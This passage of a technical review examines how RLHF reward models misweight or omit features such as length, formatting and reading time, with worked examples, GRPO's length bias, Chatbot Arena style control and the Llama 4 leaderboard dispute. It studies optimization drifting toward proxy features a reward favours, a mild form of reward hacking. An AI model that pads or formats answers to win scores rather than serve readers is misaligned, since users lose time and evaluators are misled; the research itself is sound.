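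As β grows without limit, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response that the base policy could write. If that response has the omitted attribute at its minimum, the outcome agrees with Theorem 1. But if the base policy never wrote showy answers, checking would rise toward 5 units and stay there. The results can differ because the RLHF formula only reweights responses that the base policy already produces, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can reach every state within its limits.

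The same reversal can affect a proxy that shares no attributes with true utility but correlates with it. Neth credits the idea to Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Such proxies can work because, by the covariance theorem with true utility as g, sufficiently weak optimization increases utility if utility and reward have a positive covariance under the base policy. Neth warns that these correlations are fragile and may vanish under optimization, which he explains by saying that optimization minimizes uncounted attributes. In the example, the proxy would have had a correlation of 0.80 with the utility of someone who cared only about checking, but strong optimization would still have driven checking to zero.

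### Weights that mix the reward with what people want

In Wang and Huang's effort model, the agent weights each dimension by λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the dimension's weight in the evaluation and w is its true weight. If the evaluation omits the dimension, the agent's weight is (1 − λ)w. They define a distortion index D as the agent's weight divided by the true weight. Their Corollary 1 applies when effort produces quality in the same way in every dimension, with diminishing returns. Under these conditions, a dimension covered by the evaluation gets more than its ideal share of effort exactly when D is above 1, which happens when r is greater than w. They apply this to sycophancy and length. If raters cannot tell correct but uncomfortable answers from incorrect but pleasing ones, the reward gives user satisfaction too much weight compared with accuracy. If scores rise with length while people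 prefer concise answers, length gets too much weight.

This part of the corollary is false as stated. Every D can exceed 1, but an agent with a fixed budget cannot put too much effort into every dimension. If the evaluation covered all dimensions at exactly twice their true weights, every D would be above 1, but the agent would still divide its effort ideally because the division depends only on relative weights.

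The corollary also fails in the case the model assumes, where the evaluation misses a dimension. Consider an example with three equally important dimensions, each with w = 1, where quality is the square root of effort, the budget is 9 units of effort and λ is 0.5. The ideal is 3 units each. If the evaluation covers only the first two dimensions, with weights of 4 and 1.5, the agent acts on weights of 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5. With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the agent spends about 6.98, 1.74 and 0.28 units. Under the corollary, the second dimension should get too much effort because its index is 1.25, but it gets little more than half of its ideal share.

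The proof overlooks a change in the value of effort. At the agent's optimum, one more unit of effort is worth the same amount μ\* in every dimension, measured by the weights on which the agent acts. At the ideal allocation, it is worth μ_ideal in every dimension, measured by the true weights. Write q′(e) for the extra quality that one more unit of effort produces when the dimension already gets e units. For each dimension,

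w̃ · q′(e\*) = μ\* and w · q′(e_ideal) = μ_ideal,

where w̃ is the weight on which the agent acts. Since q′ falls as effort rises, a dimension gets too much effort exactly when q′(e\*) is smaller than q′(e_ideal), which means that

D > μ\* / μ_ideal.

The corollary puts the threshold at 1, but in the example it is about 1.64, so an index of 1.25 is too low. The threshold can also be below 1. If the evaluation's weights are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the threshold is 0.70, so the first dimension gets about 5.6 units even though its index is 0.95.

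The weaker claim that the dimension with the highest index always gets too much effort still holds. The threshold always lies between the lowest and highest index, since otherwise every dimension would get more than its ideal effort or every dimension would get less. The claim supports the sycophancy example if satisfaction is the most overweighted dimension. The counterexample also means that a decline in accuracy is poor evidence that the reward omits accuracy. The reward may give accuracy more than its true weight and still reduce it if it overweights something else by more.

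Wang and Huang separately argue that a reward model with a single output gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex its internal calculations. This would classify almost every attribute as omitted. But a single score can depend on every attribute, even if nobody can tell from the score which one raised it. In their own model, true utility is the weighted sum of all dimensions, so a reward equal to it would be a single number and omit nothing.

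### Whether concision is an omitted attribute

The length example doesn't quite fit the model, which assumes that people want more of every dimension and that the evaluation gives positive weight to each dimension it covers. If people want shorter answers, the dimension should be concision, and the reward gives concision negative weight. A defender of the omission account might say that the reward counts length and leaves out concision, and that Theorem 1 therefore explains why concision declines.

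If concision just means being short, a reward that rises with length counts concision with the wrong sign rather than omitting it. Concision cannot change while length stays the same, so it is empty to say that the reward ignores concision at a fixed length. The proof of Theorem 1 lowers one attribute while holding all the others fixed, which is impossible if the attributes include both length and shortness.

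Concision could also mean information per word. A writer can then increase it by adding information at the same length or by cutting words without losing information. The reward omits concision only if neither change affects the score, so a reward that rises with length does not omit it, because cutting words lowers the score.

The reader's time is a better candidate for an omitted attribute. It depends on more than length, because an answer that begins with its conclusion lets a reader stop early. The claim that the reward omits it has testable consequences. Suppose that people value the information in an answer minus the time spent reading it, and that the reward counts the information correctly but ignores the time. Any sentence with some information in it then raises the reward, even if it isn't worth reading. If longer answers tend to be more informative, answers get longer, and readers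 lose time that the reward doesn't count.

If the reward only omits reading time, padding that adds no information should leave the score unchanged. If padding raises the score, the reward favors length itself, and the omission of reading time explains at most part of the drift. If padding lowers the score by less than readers would want, the reward penalizes length too weakly. Comparing average length before and after training cannot distinguish these three cases, because length rises in all of them if longer answers contain enough extra information.

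### What each explanation predicts

To separate the direct effect of a feature from the effect of whatever accompanies it, write the reward as

r = c · g + h,

where c is the change in score when g rises by one unit and everything else stays the same, and h is the part of the score that depends on other features. For small β, the drift in g is then

β · [c · Var(g) + Cov(g, h)].

The first term is the direct effect of the reward's weight on g. The second comes from other rewarded features that tend to appear together with g. If g is an omitted attribute, c is zero and only the second term remains.

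In the normal example above, let the reward have a standard deviation of 1, so that 2 nats corresponds to β = 2. Suppose counterfactual pairs that differ only in length show that each extra token adds 0.005 to the score. The direct effect is 2 × 0.005 × 50² = 25 tokens, and the other 47 of the 72 tokens come from features correlated with length, such as more information. Setting the weight on length to zero would cut the drift to 47 tokens at the same β. If the pairs showed no change in score, all 72 tokens would come from correlated features, and there would be no weight on length to remove.

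| | The reward omits the feature | The reward misweights the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Score when only the feature changes | No change (c = 0) | Changes by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction |
| Direction of drift | The sign of Cov(g, h) at first; toward the minimum under strong pressure if the feature competes with rewarded ones | The sign of c, unless Cov(g, h) has the opposite sign and outweighs it |
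| Size of drift at small β | β · Cov(g, h), which may be zero | β · [c · Var(g) + Cov(g, h)] |
| Effect of repairing the weight | No existing weight to reduce; the reward needs a new term | Changes the direct part of the drift and leaves β · Cov(g, h) |

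## Response length

In early RLHF experiments, answers usually grew longer, and researchers mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the reward improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, human raters compared long answers to general questions. Stack uses technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, following instructions that made one worse, so no person chose between them.

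PPO raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The Stack figure probably understates the drift, because the researchers cut answers off at 256 tokens and nearly every answer must have reached that limit. Direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, also lengthened the answers, to 164, 248 and 68 tokens.

### How much of the reward gain came with length

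Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length by sorting them into 20-token buckets. They calculated how much the average reward in each bucket changed with training, then averaged these changes, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 at similar length, which is 2% of the gain. The share was 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The Stack answers were already fairly close to the length limit before training, which may be why more of the gain there had to come from something other than length.

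The 2% is less certain than it looks because the trained model's WebGPT answers were so long that few length buckets contained answers from both before and after training. When the researchers tripled the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. Most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD still came with extra length.

However, this analysis can't show that the reward models scored length itself, because it combines the direct effect of length (c in the formula r = c · g + h) with the effect of everything that tends to accompany length, such as extra information.

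The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|.

The length reward depends only on an answer's length. Its target, L, is 156 tokens on WebGPT, where an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 156 scores 1. A panel of language models, meant to imitate human raters, compared each trained model's answers with the base policy's. On WebGPT, the panel chose the length-trained model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the ordinary reward. The corresponding figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

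This reward omits every attribute except length, including accuracy and relevance, yet the answers seemed to improve. A preference for long answers on the panel's part probably doesn't explain this. When the researchers took eight answers from the base policy and kept the longest, the panel chose it only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though these answers were longer on average (141 tokens) than the length-trained model's (118). The improvement is also unlikely to have come from good features that accompany length in the base policy's answers, since choosing the longest of eight would have selected for those too. Training changes parameters that all prompts share, and here it apparently did more than select among existing answers.

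The KL penalty seems to have mattered on WebGPT and RLCD. Without it, the length-trained models wrote 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD, and their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Removing it made little difference on Stack. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the base policy rarely writes, so the models gain length by writing more descriptive answers instead.

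### Where the weight on length comes from

For each prompt, the researchers also drew eight answers and calculated the correlation between length and reward, which averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The covariance theorem requires correlations like these, which compare answers to the same prompt. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern by plotting 4,000 outputs against the scores of a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons.

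The preference for longer answers is much weaker in the preference data. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 58% for a test set drawn from HH-RLHF. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of 55.7% corresponds to a score difference of only 0.23.

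A reward model's score can correlate strongly with length even when the weight on length is small, if little else affects the score. On new pairs, the WebGPT reward model agreed with the raters 61.5% of the time, less than six percentage points better than always choosing the longer answer. It had apparently learned few other differences that could vary the score among answers to the same prompt. Under the normal approximation, drift at a given KL divergence is proportional to the correlation, not to the size of the weight. A reward model that learns a slight preference for length and almost nothing else can therefore produce as much drift as one with a strong preference.

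To find the source of the correlation, Singhal and colleagues recorded how much higher each reward model scored the preferred answer than the rejected one in every training pair, over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero. The preferred answer was mostly the longer one in pairs that the models got right by a wide margin, and mostly the shorter one in pairs that they got wrong by a wide margin. These large errors are good evidence of misweighting, since the models scored the longer answer higher even when the shorter one was preferred.

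The weight also depends on the answer's current length. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve of score against length and found that the score rises steeply among short answers, levels off among longer ones and sometimes falls slightly among the longest. A single value of c is therefore a simplification, and the direct push toward longer answers should weaken as answers grow.

Not every reward model favors longer answers. Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgments of harmlessness, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. PPO with that reward did not lengthen answers, perhaps because a refusal is both short and harmless.

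### Balancing the data and restraining the training

If the preference for longer answers in the data causes the drift, removing it should reduce the drift. The researchers discarded pairs until, within each range of length differences, raters preferred the longer answer exactly as often as the shorter one. The correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack. But the WebGPT reward model then agreed with the raters only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, so its low correlation is not much of a success.

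The result on Stack was better. Agreement fell from 70% to 62%, but the model trained on the new scores wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the base policy. The panel chose this model's answers over the ordinary PPO model's 57% of the time.

On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though longer answers had lost their advantage in the data. One possible reason is that helpful content takes space, so a reward model that learns to recognize it will tend to score longer answers higher even without weighting length directly. Singhal and colleagues lean toward a different explanation, that a few easy, length-biased examples still dominate the training.

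They also tried three changes to the training that left the data alone. The first, reward scaling, divides the scores by their recent spread, which stabilizes PPO. The second kept answers above a length threshold out of the updates, and the third subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They also tried adding pairs in which the rejected answer belonged to a different question, to teach the reward model relevance. The table gives average lengths in tokens, with a dash where training failed to raise the reward or the researchers report no result.

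| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward scaling | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Larger KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| No updates on long answers | 127 | – | – |
| Penalty for length | – | – | 72 |
| Data balanced by length | – | 148 | 82 |
| Added mismatched answers | 139 | 256 | 112 |

Of these changes, only the balanced Stack data brought length back to its starting point. On WebGPT, though, several removed most of the growth with little loss in quality. The panel chose the 128-token answers from the run with reward scaling over the 230-token answers from ordinary PPO 49% of the time.

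On RLCD, adding mismatched answers lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.67 to 0.43, but the trained model's answers became longer than with ordinary PPO. The correlation under the base policy therefore doesn't reliably predict how far length will drift, because runs can also differ in how far they move from the base policy and in how the correlation changes during training.

### How much length people want

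Deciding that the weight on length is wrong requires some idea of the right weight, which is unlikely to be zero. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers written to be detailed beat GPT-4's ordinary answers, which in turn beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times won less than half its comparisons with the single copy, and answers filled with broad, unrelated details also did worse than ordinary ones.

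GPT-4 did not reward the padding in these versions of the padding test. This is more limited evidence about padding in practice, because an answer repeated three times is obviously defective, while the padding in the bed answer consists of new and mostly plausible sentences. A language model used as a judge may also differ from a reward model fitted to comparisons.

More information is not always worth reading. Hu and colleagues describe a request to decide whether a tweet was offensive, where GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 575 words and human voters chose one of about 200 words.

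To see what the extra text contains, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, labeled the parts of 500 answers by ten language models to mostly factual questions. On average, the core answer made up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information 21%, explanations 11.5% and conversational phrases 5%. Another 18% was irrelevant, but much of this came from the Phi-3 and Llama 3 families, so that figure is a poor guide to other models. Newer models generally added more information and explanation than older ones. Because these additions are informative, it is hard to tell from the text alone whether a reader would want them.

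Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, took a statistical approach. AlpacaEval is a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They fitted the judge's choices with

P(model's answer wins) = σ(m + φ · tanh(d/s) + t),

where m measures how good the model is relative to the baseline, t adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, d is the difference in length and s is the typical size of such differences. The function tanh makes additional length matter less as the difference grows, and φ is the weight on length. Setting d to zero then estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

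Without the correction for length, the test is easy to manipulate. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. With length controlled, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. In log odds, the scale of Bradley-Terry scores, the gap shrinks from about 1.8 to 0.4. By this estimate, length accounts for almost four fifths of the difference between the two instructions.

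The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Some openly available models trained with RLHF lost the most places, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 with short answers gained twenty. The closer match with Chatbot Arena suggests that GPT-4 as a judge gave length more weight than human voters did, though the voters may also have given it some. The regression removes the effect of anything correlated with length, including useful information, and Dubois and colleagues note that it assumes people want to compare answers as if they were equally long.

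### Growth that comes from the optimizer

Length can also grow when the reward does not depend on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found such a case in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that many developers use to train models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. It then calculates an advantage for each answer,

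A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage, A, is positive and less likely if A is negative. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers, so each token's weight is A divided by the answer's length.

Suppose a group contains two correct answers of 550 tokens each and two wrong ones, of 100 and 1,000 tokens. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. Dividing by length gives each token of the short wrong answer a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001, so the update pushes down the short answer's tokens ten times as hard. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones.

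We can model the update as reweighting whole answers, as the RLHF formula does, by multiplying each answer's probability by e^(100 · A/length) and then rescaling. If all four answers start at 25%, the short wrong one falls to 10% and the long wrong one stays at almost 25%. The average wrong answer grows from 550 to 740 tokens, and the average over all answers from 550 to 616. Without the division by length, both averages would stay at 550, because the update would treat the two wrong answers alike.

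The division does not always lengthen answers overall. If correct and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, a small update shortens the correct ones and lengthens the wrong ones, leaving the average length unchanged. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore judges the effect of a single step to be small in GRPO but larger in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole answers.

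The same paper argues that low accuracy makes answers longer because more of them are wrong, and *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives the same explanation for longer answers to hard questions. The number of wrong answers can't be the whole reason, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. For example, with one correct answer and seven wrong ones, the correct one gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. Hard questions may also need more reasoning.

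Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the division by removing it, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the resulting algorithm Dr. GRPO. They trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics with each algorithm. Answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose, so some of the growth probably reflects useful reasoning. Length kept rising after the reward gains had slowed under GRPO, but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on test questions with no loss of accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also attributes much of the growth to incorrect answers. It found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

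Neither family of theorems covers this cause. Theorem 1 concerns the state that maximizes the proxy, and the covariance theorem assumes that training follows the reward exactly. Here two wrong answers that differ only in length both score 0, so a counterfactual pair would reveal no weight on length. Only the Price equation would still describe the drift correctly.

The flaw could also have affected the earlier RLHF results. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including the one in TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used. The flaw is unlikely to be the main cause of Singhal and colleagues' results, because answers did not get longer when the reward was harmlessness and got shorter with the balanced Stack data. By late 2026, *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, presented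 Dr. GRPO as one of the standard repairs.

### Which way current models are moving

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured excess length in 76 models. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a short reply and paired each with the shortest sufficient reply. Some prompts are too vague to answer, some ask for a single fact and some ask for one line of code. To score a model, they counted the characters in each reply beyond the shortest sufficient one, took the median for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians.

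The least wordy model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, with a score of 23 characters. GPT-5.2 scored 87 and was still among the ten least wordy. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter". DeepSeek-V3.2 added more information, all of it correct, in a bulleted list of the planet's diameter, mass, composition and most famous storm, and a closing sentence calling it the undisputed king of the planets.

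Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21. That accounts for about 4% of the variation between models, and a correlation at least this strong would appear about 12% of the time if there were no trend. The same model can be brief on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5.2 exceeded the shortest reply by 21 characters on requests for code and by 190 on vague messages, where asking for clarification would have been enough. GPT-5 added 8.5 characters to factual answers, fewer than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

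More recently, at least one widely used product has moved toward shorter answers. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a new default ChatGPT model that was meant to be more concise. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reports that it uses about 30% fewer words. In a post reproduced by ForkLog (2026), OpenAI described greater concision as a change "which we heard you wanted."

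The upward drift is modest and uneven, and developers can reverse it when they try. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the change came from a different reward, different examples or different instructions, but some newer reward models do penalize verbosity. If users were asking for shorter answers, the earlier models' answers were longer than many of them wanted.

### Length and the reader's time

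The reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied do take length into account, so misweighting describes their drift better than omission does, though it need not explain all of the growth in length. In their widest errors, the models favored longer answers that the preference data had rejected, and on Stack, changing only the balance of lengths in the data reversed the drift. On RLCD, the correlation with length that remained after balancing may come from useful content. Measuring how much of the drift comes from misweighting and how much from useful content would require counterfactual pairs, and judging whether the weight on length is too high would require asking people about the same pairs. A comparison of reward models with human raters on five features, including length, comes close to this and belongs with the evidence on formatting.

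The proxy may omit the reader's time in the strict sense, because raters normally read both answers before choosing between them. By then, choosing the shorter answer saves them no time. A user who receives only one answer can still save time by stopping early, if the useful part comes first. In about 19% of the answers that Poddar and colleagues labeled, the core answer did not come first, usually because conversational text preceded it.

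One could test a reward by taking an answer that ends with its conclusion and moving that sentence to the beginning. The length and information would stay the same, but a reader in a hurry would save time. If the score did not change, the reward would not account for the time saved. A length penalty would not fix this, because it would be the same for both versions.

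## Formatting, and a direct comparison of reward models with human raters

Lists and bold text can help a reader find the useful part of an answer quickly, but they can also make a weak answer look organized. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how reward models respond to lists, bold text, emojis, links, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure".

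They took answers that contained one of these features, made a copy of each without the feature, and scored both versions with several reward models. They made 200 such counterfactual pairs for each feature. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature scored higher.

| Reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |
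| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 62 |

All three usually scored the bold version higher, but two of them usually scored the version with emojis lower. None of them strictly omits formatting. Even ArmoRM's score changed in every list pair, although it fell about as often as it rose. *SteerRM* (2026) found further evidence in features inside reward models that respond to the asterisks marking bold text and transfer well from one model to another.

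OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias. The share of pairs in which the list won rose from 68.5% with FsfairX to 84% with OffsetBias-RM.

These percentages show the direction of an effect but not its size. A reward model that adds 0.01 points for bold text every time and one that adds 3 points would both get 100%. Zhang and colleagues also treat 50% as the unbiased result, which assumes that readers don't care about formatting. They found that the answers people chose in Chatbot Arena votes contained more lists and bold text than the rejected answers, so some preference for formatting may be correct.

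### How little data it takes to tilt a reward model

Zhang and colleagues studied how a preference for formatting enters a reward model. They removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a dataset of 71,600 comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. This model scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of test pairs and the list version higher in 51%. They then added pairs that differed only in format, with the formatted version labeled as preferred.

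About 100 pairs with lists, or 0.14% of the data, raised the figure for lists to 71.5%, and about 500 raised it to 77.5%. The first 100 pairs with bold text had less effect, raising the figure for bold text to 61%, but 500 pairs raised it to 88%.

The Bradley-Terry fit helps explain why so few pairs are enough. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison gives information about the weight on lists only when one answer has more lists than the other. After the filtering, only the added pairs differed in this way, and the answer with more lists always won. A larger weight on lists therefore always improved the fit, no matter how many other comparisons the data contained. In ordinary data, answers with more lists would sometimes lose, which would limit the weight, so this experiment shows close to the largest effect that a few hundred pairs could have.

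Bold text is rare in ordinary data too. Zhang and colleagues report that it appears in fewer than 2% of responses, while lists are about 20 times as common. The weight on bold text therefore depends on relatively few comparisons, and a small imbalance among them can have a large effect.

### How training spreads a rare format

The researchers next used the tilted reward models to select answers and for training. In best-of-N sampling from Llama 3 8B, a reward model tilted toward bold text and lists raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained on the filtered data, so removing formatted examples did not prevent the drift.

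They started training from an earlier version of the model that hardly ever used bold text. They compared PPO with two forms of direct preference optimization (DPO). Offline DPO collects answers from the base policy once, while iterative DPO collects new answers from the partly trained model in each of three rounds. All three methods queried the reward model the same number of times.

| | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
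|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Under the covariance theorem, the initial drift of a feature with starting share p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 53 times as large for lists as for bold text here. With equal reward gaps, weak optimization would therefore have increased the share of lists 53 times as much as the share of bold text. PPO increased the share of lists by about 20 percentage points and the share of bold text by about 22.

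Stronger optimization changes the prediction. If a feature adds a fixed amount Δ to the reward and is otherwise unrelated to it, the exact RLHF solution multiplies the feature's odds by e^(βΔ), so a rare feature can become common after a slow start. PPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 79 and the odds of lists by 2.4, which suggests that the direct reward was considerably larger for bold text.

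Sampling also matters. Offline DPO draws five answers to each prompt and trains on the best and worst. If 0.37% of answers have bold text, fewer than 2% of these groups contain one, so the training data has few examples. Iterative DPO reached about the same level of formatting after its first round as offline DPO did by the end of training. When 4.2% of answers have bold text, about 19% of groups contain one, so the next round has many more examples to learn from.

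Drift of this size also occurred without the deliberately biased pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured two models that other developers had trained from the same base policy without adding such pairs. One used bold text in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%, and the other used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Votes between different models' answers offer another way to estimate how much people value formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the organizers of Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula that ranks the site's models:

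P(A beats B) = σ(m_A − m_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here m is a model's strength, and the four z terms compare the answers' lengths and their numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. Each z is (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), rescaled, where f is the length or count. A 20-token difference therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

The estimated weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, one more unit of relative length gives an answer a 56% chance of winning, and one more unit of lists gives it a 51% chance. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was hard to separate from a preference for length.

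Controlling for style moved Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 10th and Grok-2 mini down from 6th to 18th. LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational and that good reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how misleading such weights can be. Scale AI ran a similar regression on votes from its own chat service and found positive weights on length, formatting and even loading time, although people presumably don't enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, or that the regression omits another cause.

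The Chatbot Arena organization, later called LMArena and now Arena, has continued to extend the regression. In 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style weights had been fairly stable over time. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emojis and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced corrections for an answer's position on the screen and for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of a conversation.

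### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025, style in the arena became a public controversy. Meta had announced that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417 on the leaderboard, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). This put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public.

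On April 8, LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. It said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also announced a change in its policies. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta replied that the version was optimized for chat and was one of many variants it had been testing. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name.

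Days later, the public version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The experimental version had ranked 30 places higher, and The Decoder reports that style control moved it only from second to fifth. The two versions may have differed in other ways that voters cared about, or the style terms may have captured too little of the difference in style. The regression did not yet count emojis or tone, and the experimental version fell again when Arena added them.

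*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the arena before the release. Publishing only the highest-scoring variant would be a form of best-of-N that selects among models instead of answers, with votes as the reward. Arena estimated in its reply that even after 50 such tests, lucky voting would add only about 11 points to the winner's score, raising its win rate against an equal model by less than two percentage points. It also argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model. That holds if "better" means more popular with voters. A variant that wins because it uses more emojis has a real advantage with voters, which collecting more votes would not remove.

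### Rewriting an answer twice

Zhang and colleagues could make counterfactual pairs that differ only in bolding by deleting the asterisks around a bold phrase. Isolating jargon or flattery is harder because removing it means rewriting the text, and language models tend to change other things when they rewrite text.

For example, in *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the rise probably came from the corrections rather than the new first letter.

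Their method therefore ignores the original. If y′ is the rewrite that adds the feature and y″ is a second rewrite that removes it again, the estimated effect is the average of

r(y′) − r(y″).

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected typos. Reber and colleagues prove that this average is unbiased under two main assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on whether the rewriter adds or removes the feature, and their effect on the score must simply add to the feature's own effect.

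When they applied the method to leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. The same caution applies to Singhal and colleagues' correlations between length and reward.

### Reward models and human raters on the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare reward models with people on length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. In one example of structure, a sentence naming three benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list. In the example of vagueness, an explanation of how exercise reduces visceral fat becomes a statement that exercise "supports health" and helps with weight.

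Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online raters judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness, because those questions concerned language-processing research. Four reward models scored the same pairs. They had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from random choice. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, but the results differed greatly between features.

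| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

For structure, the reward models disagreed with people in only 12.6% of pairs. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, since two judges who each choose the list 89.5% of the time for unrelated reasons would disagree in only 19% of pairs. But the result is good evidence that the reward models were not wrong to favor lists in these pairs, at least by the raters' standard.

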